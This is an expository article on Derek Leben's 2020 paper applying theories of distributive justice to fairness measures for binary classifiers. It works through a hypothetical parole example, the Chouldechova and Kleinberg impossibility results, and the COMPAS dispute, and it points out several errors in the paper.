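# Derek Leben's "Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning" (2020)

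## The fairness measures the paper compares and why they conflict

*Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, by the philosopher Derek Leben, was published in the proceedings of the 2020 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. It concerns binary classifiers, which sort each case into one of two classes, such as "approve" or "reject" for a loan applicant, or "dangerous" or "safe" for a prisoner. All such models make mistakes, and these may affect one social group more than another. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure this disparity, some of which conflict. Binns (2017) had concluded in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that somebody must choose between measures before the technical work of removing unfairness can begin, and had suggested looking to moral and political philosophy for arguments about which to choose. Leben takes up that suggestion. He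 treats rates of success and error across groups as something to distribute, as a planner might distribute money, and works out which measures each theory of just distribution would favour, without saying which theory is right.

### The measures, on one example

Here y is a person's true class and ŷ is the predicted one, with 1 for having the trait in question and 0 for lacking it. In the paper's main example the trait is reoffending after release, and ŷ = 1 is the label "high risk". A true positive is a prisoner labeled high risk who reoffends, and a false positive is one who does not. A true negative is a prisoner labeled low risk who does not reoffend, and a false negative is one who does. "Positive" does not mean desirable. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, warn that people want to be in the positive class in hiring but usually want to avoid it in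 risk assessment, and that this often causes confusion.

Leben invents a model to assist parole decisions and applies it to 600 white and 200 black prisoners, with the following results:

| Outcome | White prisoners | Black prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (high risk, reoffend) | 270 | 90 |
| False positives (high risk, do not reoffend) | 30 | 10 |
| False negatives (low risk, reoffend) | 20 | 50 |
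| True negatives (low risk, do not reoffend) | 280 | 50 |
| Total | 600 | 200 |

Since the groups differ in size, only rates allow a comparison, and the measures differ mainly in what they divide by.

Demographic parity holds when the same share of each whole group receives the positive prediction. The sample classifier satisfies it, labelling 300 of 600 white prisoners and 100 of 200 black prisoners high risk. (The paper's formula uses the ratio of positive to negative predictions, which is equal across groups exactly when the share is.) The measure does not depend on whether the labels are right. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a decision-maker could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match, and that it can rule out a perfect predictor.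 Leben's example supports the second objection, because the base rate (the share of a group that truly has the trait) is 48.3% for the white prisoners and 70% for the black prisoners, so a model that never made a mistake would miss demographic parity by more than twenty percentage points. In an example from Binns, men reoffend more often than women, and forcing equal rates on a recidivism model could keep women in prison longer despite their lower risk.

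Predictive parity uses the number of people who received a given prediction as its denominator, and the paper splits it into two measures. Positive predictive parity holds when the same share of positive predictions is correct in each group. This share is usually called the positive predictive value (PPV), and in the sample it is 90% for both white prisoners (270/300) and black prisoners (90/100). Negative predictive parity is the same condition for negative predictions. Leben defines it but never computes it for the sample classifier, although the gap between groups is larger on this measure than on any other in the example. A low-risk label is correct for 280 of 300 white prisoners (93.3%) and 50 of 100 black prisoners (50%).

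The remaining two measures divide by the number of people in a true class. False positive parity compares false positive rates, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model labels high risk. That rate is 30 of 310 for white prisoners (9.7%) and 10 of 60 for black prisoners (16.7%). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly divides by everyone with a positive prediction, which gives one minus the PPV. On the sample classifier that is 10% for both groups, so the disparity doesn't show.

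Equality of opportunity compares true positive rates, which here means the share of reoffenders whom the model labels high risk. The rates are 270 of 290 (93.1%) for one group and 90 of 140 (64.3%) for the other. The name comes from Hardt and colleagues, who were thinking of a positive class that people want to be in, such as borrowers who will repay. They required that such borrowers have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The name fits parole poorly because a high-risk label there means staying in prison, and Leben admits that it works better for something like hiring.

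| Rate | White prisoners | Black prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48.3% | 70.0% |
| Labelled high risk (demographic parity) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Positive predictions correct (positive predictive parity) | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Negative predictions correct (negative predictive parity) | 93.3% | 50.0% |
| False positive rate (false positive parity) | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| True positive rate (equality of opportunity) | 93.1% | 64.3% |

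Hardt and colleagues also proposed equalized odds, which requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Among people with the same true class, group membership then makes no difference to the chance of a positive prediction. The paper covers this measure in a single sentence, although the best-known statement of the conflict between fairness measures uses it.

Calibration is the counterpart of predictive parity for models that produce a score instead of a yes or no. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, the proportion of people with a given score who have the predicted trait equals that score. For example, seven in ten white prisoners with a score of 0.7 reoffend, and so do seven in ten black prisoners with that score. Leben works with predictive parity and leaves calibration aside. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate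 impact*, points out that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity once someone labels everyone above a threshold high risk. Suppose that 100 people in each group score above the threshold, all of them at either 0.6 or 0.9. If 80 people in the first group score 0.9 and only 20 in the second do, then 84% of the first group's high-risk people will reoffend and 66% of the second's, even though the score is calibrated within both groups.

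Barocas and colleagues note that ordinary training, with no fairness constraint, often produces scores that are roughly calibrated for each group, at least when the data reveal group membership directly or through other features. Such training generally does not produce equal error rates. When base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will usually have different error rates in different groups.

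### The conflict

The impossibility result, in the form that concerns classifiers, is that predictive parity and equalized odds cannot both hold when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Chouldechova derives it from an identity that takes only a few lines to prove. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN people with the trait and (1 − p)N people without it. The number of true positives is the true positive rate (TPR) times pN. Among the positive predictions, wrong ones stand to right ones in the ratio (1 − PPV)/PPV, so the number of false positives is

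TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who lack the trait gives the false positive rate (FPR):

**FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.**

The sample classifier obeys it, as any classifier must. For the black prisoners, (140/60) × (10/90) × (90/140) comes to 10/60, or 16.7%.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, the second and third factors are equal, so the false positive rates can differ only through the first factor, which depends only on the base rate. With Leben's base rates, a PPV of 90% and a true positive rate of 80% for both groups, the false positive rate must be 8.3% for the white prisoners and 20.7% for the black prisoners. More data or a better algorithm might change PPV and the true positive rate, but the gap remains as long as those two stay equal across groups and some positive predictions are wrong.

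One can also come at the conflict from the other end, by imposing equalized odds and watching predictive parity fail. Hardt and colleagues show how to adjust a finished classifier so that its error rates match, if necessary by changing some predictions at random. Applied to the sample classifier, one such adjustment would switch about 32% of the white prisoners' high-risk labels to low risk, and about 11% of their low-risk labels to high risk. White prisoners would then have the same rates as black prisoners, a true positive rate of 64.3% and a false positive rate of 16.7%. But a high-risk label would now be correct for only 78% of the white prisoners who received it, against 90% of the black prisoners, and the model would make more mistakes about white prisoners without making fewer about anyone else. (It is not the only possible adjustment, and Hardt and colleagues give a method for finding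 the least costly one.)

The conflict disappears if base rates are equal, because the first factor is then the same for both groups, or if prediction is perfect, because there are no errors to distribute. The identity doesn't strictly require perfect prediction, since a PPV of 100% already brings both false positive rates to zero, even if the model misses some reoffenders. But when base rates differ, such a model would fail negative predictive parity, so satisfying positive and negative predictive parity along with equalized odds does require perfect prediction.

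Leben cites a second theorem next to Chouldechova's, and it is not quite the same result. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, deal with scores, and no cut-off enters into it. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the trait receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who lack the trait receive the same average score in both groups.

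The second and third conditions generalize equal error rates. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if base rates are equal or the available features predict every outcome with certainty. Let a be the average score of people who lack the trait and b the average score of those who have it. In a calibrated group, the overall average score equals the base rate p, so (1 − p)a + pb = p, or a/(1 − b) = p/(1 − p). Two groups with the same a and b must therefore have the same p, unless prediction is perfect (a = 0 and b = 1). With Leben's base rates, if reoffenders average 0.75 in both groups, non-reoffenders must average 0.23 among white prisoners and 0.58 among black prisoners.

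Neither theorem is a special case of the other. Chouldechova's requires only the positive half of predictive parity, but it applies to a single cut-off. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers scores with any number of levels, produced by any method, including human judgment. They also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so allowing small violations does not generally remove the conflict. Whether the conflict forces anyone to make a moral choice is a separate, disputed question.

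### The COMPAS dispute

Both theorems grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the figures for Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had scored 5 or more. The opposite error was more common for white defendants, with 47.7% of white reoffenders and 28.0% of black reoffenders having scored below 5.

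Northpointe replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. In ProPublica's own figures, the reoffending rates among defendants with higher scores were close, at 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica's analysis, defended the score as calibrated. Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova, working with the same data, put the base rates at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants and concluded that the difference in error rates was a direct consequence of predictive parity under unequal base rates. The identity gives a rough estimate of how much of that difference the base rates explain. If both groups had the PPV (61%) and true positive rate (63%) that ProPublica found for all defendants together, the false positive rates would be about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap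 about three quarters the size of the one ProPublica reported.

Leben correctly reports that Northpointe defended COMPAS by its positive predictive parity, but his account of the dispute contains one error, the later claim that the company also emphasized demographic parity. According to its title, Northpointe's 2016 report demonstrates "accuracy equity and predictive parity", and Binns explains that accuracy equity concerns a model's overall accuracy in each group. COMPAS also did not satisfy demographic parity. By ProPublica's counts, 2,174 of 3,696 black defendants (58.8%) had a score of 5 or more, against 854 of 2,454 white defendants (34.8%). *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MS&E 125 course, gives 57.6% and 33.1% for a more tightly filtered sample. A different cut-off would hardly have helped, since black defendants were spread evenly over the ten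 scores while white defendants clustered at the low end.

The paper may have carried the feature over from its own sample classifier, which does satisfy demographic parity. The two also differ in that COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders and 52% of white ones, whereas the sample classifier flags 64% and 93%. ProPublica complained that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for black people and a higher false negative rate for white people. Leben's sample classifier reproduces the first disparity but reverses the second. It labels only 50% of black people high-risk although 70% reoffend, so it is bound to miss many black reoffenders.

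## Rights-based principles: intention, compensation, contribution and desert

Leben substitutes social groups for people and rates for money, so that a classifier is fair, according to a given theory, to the extent that its rates are close to the shares the theory prescribes. Leben makes this substitution conditionally ("if this characterization is apt") and doesn't argue that rates are goods.

Leben divides the theories into two families. Consequence-based principles rank distributions by their effects on well-being, either the total or that of whoever is worst off. Rights-based principles, which he calls deontological, start from what each party has a right to. Some prescribe equal shares, either for the whole population or for part of it, such as the intended beneficiaries or the people a process harms. Others prescribe shares in proportion to each party's contribution or effort.

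All the rights-based principles have the same mathematical form. A planner has a total S to divide among n people. Person i receives d and has a fair share F, and the planner chooses the division that minimises the sum of the distances between d and F. The principles differ only in how they define F:

- Equal shares: F = S/n.
- Contribution: F = S × R/ΣR, where R is the resources the person put in and ΣR is everyone's resources together.
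- Desert: F = S × W/ΣW, where W is the part of R that came from work. Leben assumes that whatever did not come from work came from luck.

In Leben's example, the planner has $10 to split between Alice and Bob in whole dollars. Equal shares give (5,5). If Alice put in $3 and Bob $2, the contribution principle gives (6,4). If Alice worked for only $1 of her $3, while Bob worked for all of his $2, the desert principle entitles Alice to a third of the money and Bob to two thirds, or $3.33 and $6.67. That isn't possible in whole dollars, and Leben writes that (3,7) and (4,6) are equally good, so the planner must choose between them at random. This is a mistake, because (3,7) is closer to the fair shares. It misses each by 33 cents, while (4,6) misses each by 67 cents.

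The analogy with money is loose because a better model can lower both groups' error rates at once, whereas a dollar for Alice is a dollar less for Bob. When base rates differ, it is also impossible to equalize every measure across groups. Leben's egalitarians therefore have to decide which measures count, which they can do by considering what the designers intend or whom the classifier harms.

### Intention

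On the intention view, people are responsible for what they aim at, not for side effects they merely foresee. Leben takes the aim of a classifier to be the classifications themselves. Designers are then responsible for measures of the form p(α | ŷ), the probability of some feature α given the prediction. He lists demographic parity, positive predictive parity and negative predictive parity. Unequal error rates count as side effects. He compares this with police who defend predictive policing by claiming they only go where the crime is.

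His sentence drawing the contrast seems to lack a "not". As printed, it describes other inequalities as merely foreseen ones "for which the designers should be held morally responsible", which would erase the difference between aims and side effects. Demographic parity also does not fit the form he gives, because it compares p(ŷ = 1) across groups and so measures the prediction rather than conditioning on it. One could still include it because it concerns the classifications directly.

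The sample classifier passes on demographic parity and positive predictive parity. It fails on negative predictive parity, by 93.3% to 50%. No redesign could make it pass on all three. If s is the share of a group that the model labels high risk, and NPV is the share of low-risk labels that are correct, then in any group

**base rate = s × PPV + (1 − s) × (1 − NPV).**

The base rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.067, or 48.3%, for the white prisoners and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%, for the black prisoners. If s, PPV and NPV were all equal across groups, the base rates would be equal too. So when base rates differ, no classifier, even a perfectly accurate one, can satisfy all three measures, and someone who holds the intention view still has to choose among them.

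It is also unclear whether designers aim at the labels. A parole board presumably uses a model to keep future reoffenders in prison and release everyone else. If so, its aim concerns how the model treats people of each true class, which is what error rates measure. A disparity may also be wrong even if nobody intends it. In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook, Barocas and colleagues argue that some criteria do little to serve a decision-maker's goals but still put one group at a systematic disadvantage. Relying on such criteria can amount to relying on group membership itself, whatever the motive.

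Predictive parity has a better defence, which doesn't depend on intentions. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, points out that a false positive rate describes people whose true class is already known, whereas predictions are made before anyone knows it. The decision-maker knows the prediction, and a sound estimate of risk has to use all the available evidence. The relevant risk is then the chance that a positive prediction is wrong, which is 10% for both groups in the sample. Before the model assigns any labels, a prisoner's risk of being wrongly labelled high-risk is also the same in each group, at 5% (30 of 600 and 10 of 200). The gap in false positive rates appears only among non-reoffenders, who make up a smaller share of the black group.

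Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows that he isn't carrying a bomb. For this passenger, the false positive rate is the right measure of the risk he runs at the security check. But Hinsch argues that security staff cannot have a general duty to act on what passengers know about themselves. This seems right about what the staff should believe, but it doesn't settle who should bear the burden of their mistakes, and Hinsch agrees that unequal error rates still raise questions of social justice.

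### Compensation

The compensation view starts from the people whom a classifier makes worse off. Leben finds it in Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, which describes an open-source toolkit for checking models for bias. They distinguish punitive interventions, such as housing inspections that can lead to fines, from assistive ones, such as help for people at risk of homelessness. In Leben's version of their rule, a punitive classifier should have equal false positive rates across groups and an assistive one equal false negative rates. He puts both halves into one formula. If θ is the undesirable prediction, the rate to equalise is

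**p(ŷ = θ | y = 1 − θ).**

For a risk assessment, the undesirable prediction is 1 ("high risk"), so the formula gives the false positive rate. For a loan, the undesirable prediction is 0 ("not eligible"), so the formula gives the false negative rate. The toolkit compares groups by the ratio of their rates. Under the tolerance that Saleiro and colleagues give as an example, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 passes. The sample classifier fails because the ratio of its false positive rates is 1.72.

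The toolkit's rule is looser than Leben's. For punitive uses, its developers recommend looking at the false positive rate, the false discovery rate (one minus the PPV), or both. The sample classifier passes the false discovery rate test. The toolkit's rule therefore leaves open the choice between the two rates that divided ProPublica and Northpointe. Leben makes that choice without arguing for it.

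Leben quotes the remark that help given to false positives "will not hurt them" from a case study on recidivism by Saleiro and colleagues. A large US city wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people at highest risk of reoffending, out of about 400,000. Because the intervention was assistive, the study focused on missed people rather than false alarms. Saleiro and colleagues judged the false negative rate unsuitable for so short a list. A random pick from the pool would have been right 4.4% of the time, which implies roughly 17,600 future reoffenders, so even a perfect list of 150 would have missed over 99% of them. They instead compared false omission rates (the share of unselected people who do reoffend), which were 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people. A prediction of reoffending can therefore require parity in false alarms or in missed people, depending on how it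 is used.

Leben raises two objections to the compensation view. First, it permits any amount of inequality in beneficial mistakes, including the difference in the sample, where 35.7% of black reoffenders and 6.9% of white reoffenders receive a low-risk label. Second, he doubts that one can separate the people a classifier makes better off from those it makes worse off. Releasing a dangerous prisoner harms the public, though not the prisoner. The toolkit's case studies give this doubt some support. In one, Saleiro and colleagues checked both kinds of error for a model that flagged police officers for training or counselling.

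The starting point raises a further difficulty, because Leben defines an assistive intervention as one that confers a benefit the recipients would otherwise lack. A prisoner seeking parole is already in prison, so by this definition release is a benefit and the parole model is assistive. The formula gives the same result whether or not release counts as a benefit, because wrongly imposing more prison and wrongly withholding release are the same error. But the formula also covers a refused loan, which leaves the applicant no worse off than before. It covers the mistakes that deny people the better outcome, whatever their prior state, so it doesn't express a principle that equalises harms but not benefits.

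Leben links the view to the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who defended a principle of compensation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, those who forbid others, for the sake of security, to do things that only might cause harm must compensate them for the disadvantages the ban causes. Someone detained on a prediction is in a similar situation. But the principle would require compensating that person regardless of group, and doesn't imply that error rates should be equal across groups.

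### Contribution

The contribution principle, which Leben calls Libertarian, requires identifying what each group has put into the classification. He proposes treating a group's base rate as its "investment", so white prisoners contribute 48.3% and black prisoners 70%. In the $10 example, Alice was entitled to exactly $6, so a split that was too equal was as wrong as one that was too unequal. Leben doesn't object to too much equality in classifiers, because the ideal there is no errors for anyone. Inequality in error rates is unfair only if it exceeds the inequality in base rates, and a smaller inequality is "unfortunate, but not unfair".

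Leben does not apply this test to the sample classifier, and his verbal statement of it gives different results from his formula. The verbal statement compares the gap between the groups' error rates with the gap between their base rates. The formula requires that a group's error rate divided by the sum of both groups' error rates not exceed its base rate divided by the sum of both base rates.

| Rate | White prisoners | Black prisoners | Gap in percentage points | Black prisoners' share of the sum |
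|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48.3% | 70.0% | 21.7 | 59.2% |
| False positive rate | 9.7% | 16.7% | 7.0 | 63.3% |
| False negative rate | 6.9% | 35.7% | 28.8 | 83.8% |

The false negatives fail whether one compares gaps or shares. The false positives pass on gaps, since 7.0 is well below 21.7, but fail on shares, since 63.3% is more than 59.2%. It is therefore unclear whether the disparity at the centre of the COMPAS dispute satisfies the principle.

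Neither version works well in general. Comparing gaps is very lenient towards models with low error rates. False positive rates of 1% for white prisoners and 20% for black prisoners would pass because they are only 19 points apart. Comparing shares is too strict for Leben's purpose, which is to excuse a model that merely passes on existing inequality. By Chouldechova's identity, if two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate, the ratio of their false positive rates equals the ratio of their odds, p/(1 − p). When base rates differ, this is always larger than the ratio of the base rates, so every such model fails unless it has no false positives. For example, a PPV of 90% and a true positive rate of 80% lead to false positive rates of 8.3% and 20.7%, which give black prisoners a share of 71%.

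More fundamentally, a base rate does not look like a contribution. Leben ties the principle to what each person has contributed at the time of consent, and prisoners neither agree to the classification nor put anything into it. Alice's $3 helped to produce the $10, but a group's rate of reoffending produces nothing to share. The "investment" also belongs to the wrong people, since a black prisoner who will not reoffend has added nothing to the 70% that is supposed to justify his higher risk of a wrongful label. Hinsch assumes that moral claims belong primarily to persons and that any claims of groups must derive from theirs. On that assumption, it is hard to see how one prisoner's conduct could reduce what another is owed.

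The name "Libertarian" can also be misleading. Leben cites Ayn Rand for the principle, but Nozick, whose libertarianism is the most discussed in philosophy, rejected principles of this kind. In *Distributive Justice*, Nozick (1974) calls a principle patterned if it makes shares vary with some natural dimension of people, such as "marginal product" or "how hard he tries". Leben's contribution and desert principles both fit that description. In Nozick's own theory, people are entitled to whatever they justly acquired or justly received from someone entitled to it, and the resulting distribution need not follow any pattern.

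Nozick's main argument uses the example of Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star. The example begins with any distribution the reader considers just. A million people then each choose to pay Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play, and he ends up with $250,000. Nozick argues that if the original holdings were just and everybody paid freely, the new distribution is also just, even though it no longer fits the original pattern. He adds that restoring the pattern would require constantly interfering in people's lives. John Rawls replied that principles of justice govern the basic rules of a society, including taxes that people can foresee, so nobody needs to interfere without warning.

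The Chamberlain case has little force against fairness measures, because prisoners cannot give or sell their risk labels to one another. Nozick's emphasis on history matters more. Leben writes that libertarians do not hold a classifier responsible for unequal base rates, even if these result from historical oppression. But Nozick's theory includes a principle for rectifying past injustice. He leaves its details open, and correcting the injustice may not be the classifier's job. Still, under his theory, one could not assume that a base rate is a just starting point without asking how it came about.

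### Desert

Advocates of desert object to using the base rate because it may reflect oppression or bad luck. Leben assigns them conditional demographic parity, which requires groups to receive each prediction at the same rate among people who are alike on certain legitimate factors. For parole, prior convictions might be a legitimate factor, but the education of a prisoner's parents might not be, even if it predicts reoffending very well. White prisoners with three prior convictions should then get the high-risk label as often as black prisoners with three.

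Overall rates may still differ between groups. Suppose a model labels 80% of prisoners with three or more convictions high risk, and 20% of the rest, among both black and white prisoners. If half of the white prisoners and three quarters of the black prisoners have three or more convictions, the model will label 50% of the white group and 65% of the black group high risk. It satisfies conditional parity but not demographic parity. Leben's sample data do not include convictions, so no one can run this version of the test on them.

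Leben does test equality of opportunity, which he treats as the broadest version, with the true class y = 1 as the only legitimate factor. The sample classifier fails because it labels 93% of white reoffenders and 64% of black reoffenders high risk. He motivates the measure by quoting an example from Hardt's blog post *approaching fairness* (2016). A luxury hotel chain shows a promotion to wealthy white people, who are likely to visit, and to less affluent black people, who are not. Demographic parity permits this as long as the same fraction of each group sees the promotion. Hardt adds that this could happen without malice if the advertiser had little data on the minority and was more or less guessing.

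The example counts against demographic parity but does not support desert. The likely visitors' wealth makes them likely to visit, and that wealth may be a matter of luck. Barocas and colleagues distinguish merit, the qualities that help an institution reach its goals, from desert, how well a person has done on the criteria the institution is expected to judge by. Being likely to book a room is at most merit. Reoffending after release is not past effort either, and Leben himself writes that desert theorists care only about past behaviour.

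Leben also counts Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) as desert theorists, but he summarizes their paper, *Fairness Through Awareness*, inaccurately. He says they place individuals in a space that measures desert and judge a model by the average distance between members of different groups. Their distance actually measures how similar two people are for the task at hand, and their condition applies to every pair of people. If M(x) is the set of probabilities that person x receives each label, the distance between M(x) and M(y) may not exceed the distance between x and y. Two prisoners at a distance of 0.1 could differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of a high-risk label. Without randomness, any two people less than the maximum distance of 1 apart would have to receive the same label.

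Leben adds that this work explicitly draws on John Roemer, a theorist of equal opportunity who wants to remove the effects of luck. Dwork and colleagues mention two of Roemer's books in a survey of related literature but do not build on them. Their proposal for affirmative action comes closest to Leben's reading. It would adjust the distances so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group, on the view that unequal access to resources has left some potential undeveloped.

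Leben's main objection to desert is that nobody can properly separate work from luck. People who work hard do so partly because of their parents, role models, education and genes, none of which they earned. Taken to its limit, this argument reduces W to zero for everyone, which makes the fair share W/ΣW undefined. Roemer offers a partial solution, which Barocas and colleagues describe as deciding "when the competition starts". A society can agree to hold people responsible only for what they do after a certain point in life, without claiming that their effort is free of luck. People will disagree about where to set that point, which in the parole example would determine whether a conviction at sixteen counts as a legitimate factor.

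A separate problem is that Leben applies equality of opportunity to parole with y = 1, the prisoners who will reoffend, as the class that matters. Hardt and colleagues defined the measure for the "advantaged" class, which in parole is the prisoners who will not reoffend. These prisoners should have an equal chance of release whatever their group, so p(ŷ = 0 | y = 0) should be equal across groups. In the sample, it is 90.3% for white prisoners (280/310) and 83.3% for black prisoners (50/60).

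The classifier fails equality of opportunity under either coding, but the disadvantaged group changes. With Leben's coding, the 64% means that black reoffenders avoid the high-risk label more often than white reoffenders do, which is to their advantage. If release is the favourable outcome, black prisoners who would not reoffend lose out. The share of non-reoffenders labelled low risk is one minus the false positive rate, so equality of opportunity then requires equal false positive rates. The compensation view, a rival theory of justice, leads to the same test in this case.

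## Judging a classifier by its consequences

The rights-based views all end by comparing rates between groups. Consequentialists judge a decision by its outcomes, so they care about an inequality in these rates only if it affects how well people's lives go. For Leben's utilitarian, the fact that a model labels more of one group high risk does not matter in itself.

Parity can even leave some members of every group worse off. In an example from *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), screening for diabetes is worthwhile for anyone whose risk exceeds 1.5%. Under that rule, doctors would screen 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. To screen every group at the same rate, say 85%, they would have to screen some White patients whose risk is too low to justify it and skip some patients in the other groups who would benefit.

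Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, add that parity measures cover only the people a model classifies, and only the immediate results. A loan may transform a borrower's life or ruin the borrower financially, and equal approval rates do not distinguish between these outcomes. Leben's approach is broader because it counts effects on the public and makes some allowance for long-term harm to black communities.

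### Utilities and weights

Leben stipulates that releasing a dangerous prisoner causes 400 units of harm to the public. Detaining any prisoner costs the prisoner and their family 100 units, and another 100 if the prisoner would not have reoffended. His table gives the following values:

| Outcome | Prisoner | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | −100 | 400 | 300 |
| False positive | −200 | 0 | −200 |
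| False negative | 100 | −400 | −300 |
| True negative | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Leben writes in the accompanying text that false positives and false negatives leave the public unaffected, but the table shows that he means false positives and true negatives, the two outcomes for peaceful prisoners.

The table also counts some harms twice. The 400 units appear as a gain to the public when the prisoner stays in prison and as a loss when the prisoner is released, so the two outcomes differ by 800 units for the public.

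Leben brings in fairness by multiplying some utilities by a weight. Keeping peaceful black prisoners in jail may have a greater social cost, he suggests, because it perpetuates a historical cycle of deprivation. He therefore multiplies false positives and true negatives by 1.4 for black prisoners and leaves everything else at 1. He stops before adding up the results, which are:

| Outcome | White prisoners | Black prisoners |
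|---|---|---|
| True positives | 270 × 300 = 81,000 | 90 × 300 = 27,000 |
| False positives | 30 × −200 = −6,000 | 10 × 1.4 × −200 = −2,800 |
| False negatives | 20 × −300 = −6,000 | 50 × −300 = −15,000 |
| True negatives | 280 × 100 = 28,000 | 50 × 1.4 × 100 = 7,000 |
| Total | 97,000 | 16,200 |

The model scores 113,200 in total, which is useful only for comparison with another model. The average per prisoner is about 162 for the white group and 81 for the black group. These figures include the public's utilities, so the lower average does not mean that black prisoners fare worse. The unweighted utilities in the prisoner column average exactly −5 for both groups, because the model detains half of each group and wrongly detains 5% of each, and nothing else affects the prisoners' own utilities.

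The figure of 1.4 is roughly the ratio of the groups' base rates, 70% to 48.3%. It is hard to see why that ratio should measure the harm of deprivation. If black and white prisoners reoffended equally often, the weight would be 1, however much deprivation black communities had suffered. Men reoffend more often than women, so the same method would give wrongly detaining a man more weight than wrongly detaining a woman. The recorded rates may also be inaccurate. Heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods can lead to more arrests for the same conduct, which would inflate the weight.

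It is also unclear what the weight represents. Card and Smith report that most consequentialists want an impartial measure of value, one that gives no arbitrary priority to particular people. A utilitarian can accept the weight as shorthand for further harms, such as those to a prisoner's neighbourhood, but would then need evidence of their size. Those harms might also arise when a black reoffender goes to prison, yet Leben does not weight true positives.

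### A different threshold for each race

The utilities imply a rule for individual decisions. Let p be the probability that a prisoner will reoffend and w the weight for the prisoner's group. Detention has an expected utility of 300p − 200w(1 − p), and release has −300p + 100w(1 − p). Detention is better when 600p > 300w(1 − p), which simplifies to

**p > w/(2 + w).**

The threshold is 33.3% for white prisoners (w = 1) and 41.2% for black prisoners (w = 1.4). If a black prisoner and a white prisoner both had a 38% risk, the parole board would release the black prisoner and detain the white prisoner. If each harm counted only once, the thresholds would be 40% and 48.3%.

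In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of rule for pretrial detention. They let c be the cost of detaining someone, measured in violent crimes prevented. If c is the same for everyone, the best policy is to detain every defendant whose risk exceeds c. They proved that if detention rates or false positive rates must be equal across races, the best policy still uses thresholds, but these generally differ by race. Thresholds are best under equal false positive rates because any other rule detains some people while releasing riskier members of the same group. Detaining some of the riskier people instead can catch more future offenders without changing the number of false positives.

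They used data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County to estimate how equalising rates between black and white defendants would affect violent crime, always detaining 30% of defendants overall. A single risk threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Equalising these false positive rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and equalising detention rates raised it by an estimated 9%.

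Leben's weighted rule is the same policy, except that c depends on race. Race-specific thresholds then don't reduce weighted utility, because the weights already count a black prisoner's wrongful detention as worse. They may still lead to more crime, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect US courts to apply strict scrutiny to them, the most demanding standard of review for equal protection. A single threshold avoids this legal problem and holds everyone to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also mention that detaining the sole caretaker of children arguably does more harm to society. A weight for circumstances like that would have a clearer link to well-being than Leben's and would not classify people by race.

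Some other parity measures lead to stranger rules. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) summarises proofs that the best policy with equal positive predictive values across groups may need an upper cutoff on scores as well as a lower one. A parole board following such a policy could have to release a group's riskiest prisoners while detaining less risky ones.

### Whether maximising utility increases parity

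Leben claims that, because of the weights, optimising for utility "will also produce increased parity between groups". The sample classifier provides a counterexample. Suppose a new model catches 20 more black reoffenders, at the cost of 10 more false positives among black prisoners, and treats white prisoners as before. Each additional reoffender caught adds 600 units and each new false positive subtracts 1.4 × 300 = 420, so weighted utility rises by 12,000 − 4,200 = 7,800. The rates change as follows:

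| Rate | White prisoners | Black prisoners, old model | Black prisoners, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50.0% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Positive predictions correct | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| Negative predictions correct | 93.3% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| False positive rate | 9.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| True positive rate | 93.1% | 64.3% | 78.6% |

The gap in true positive rates narrows by half, but the false positive rate for black prisoners doubles, and the model no longer satisfies demographic parity or positive predictive parity. The public gains 16,000 units from the change, while black prisoners lose 8,200, even with their weight included. That weight would have to exceed 4 for the old model to have the higher total.

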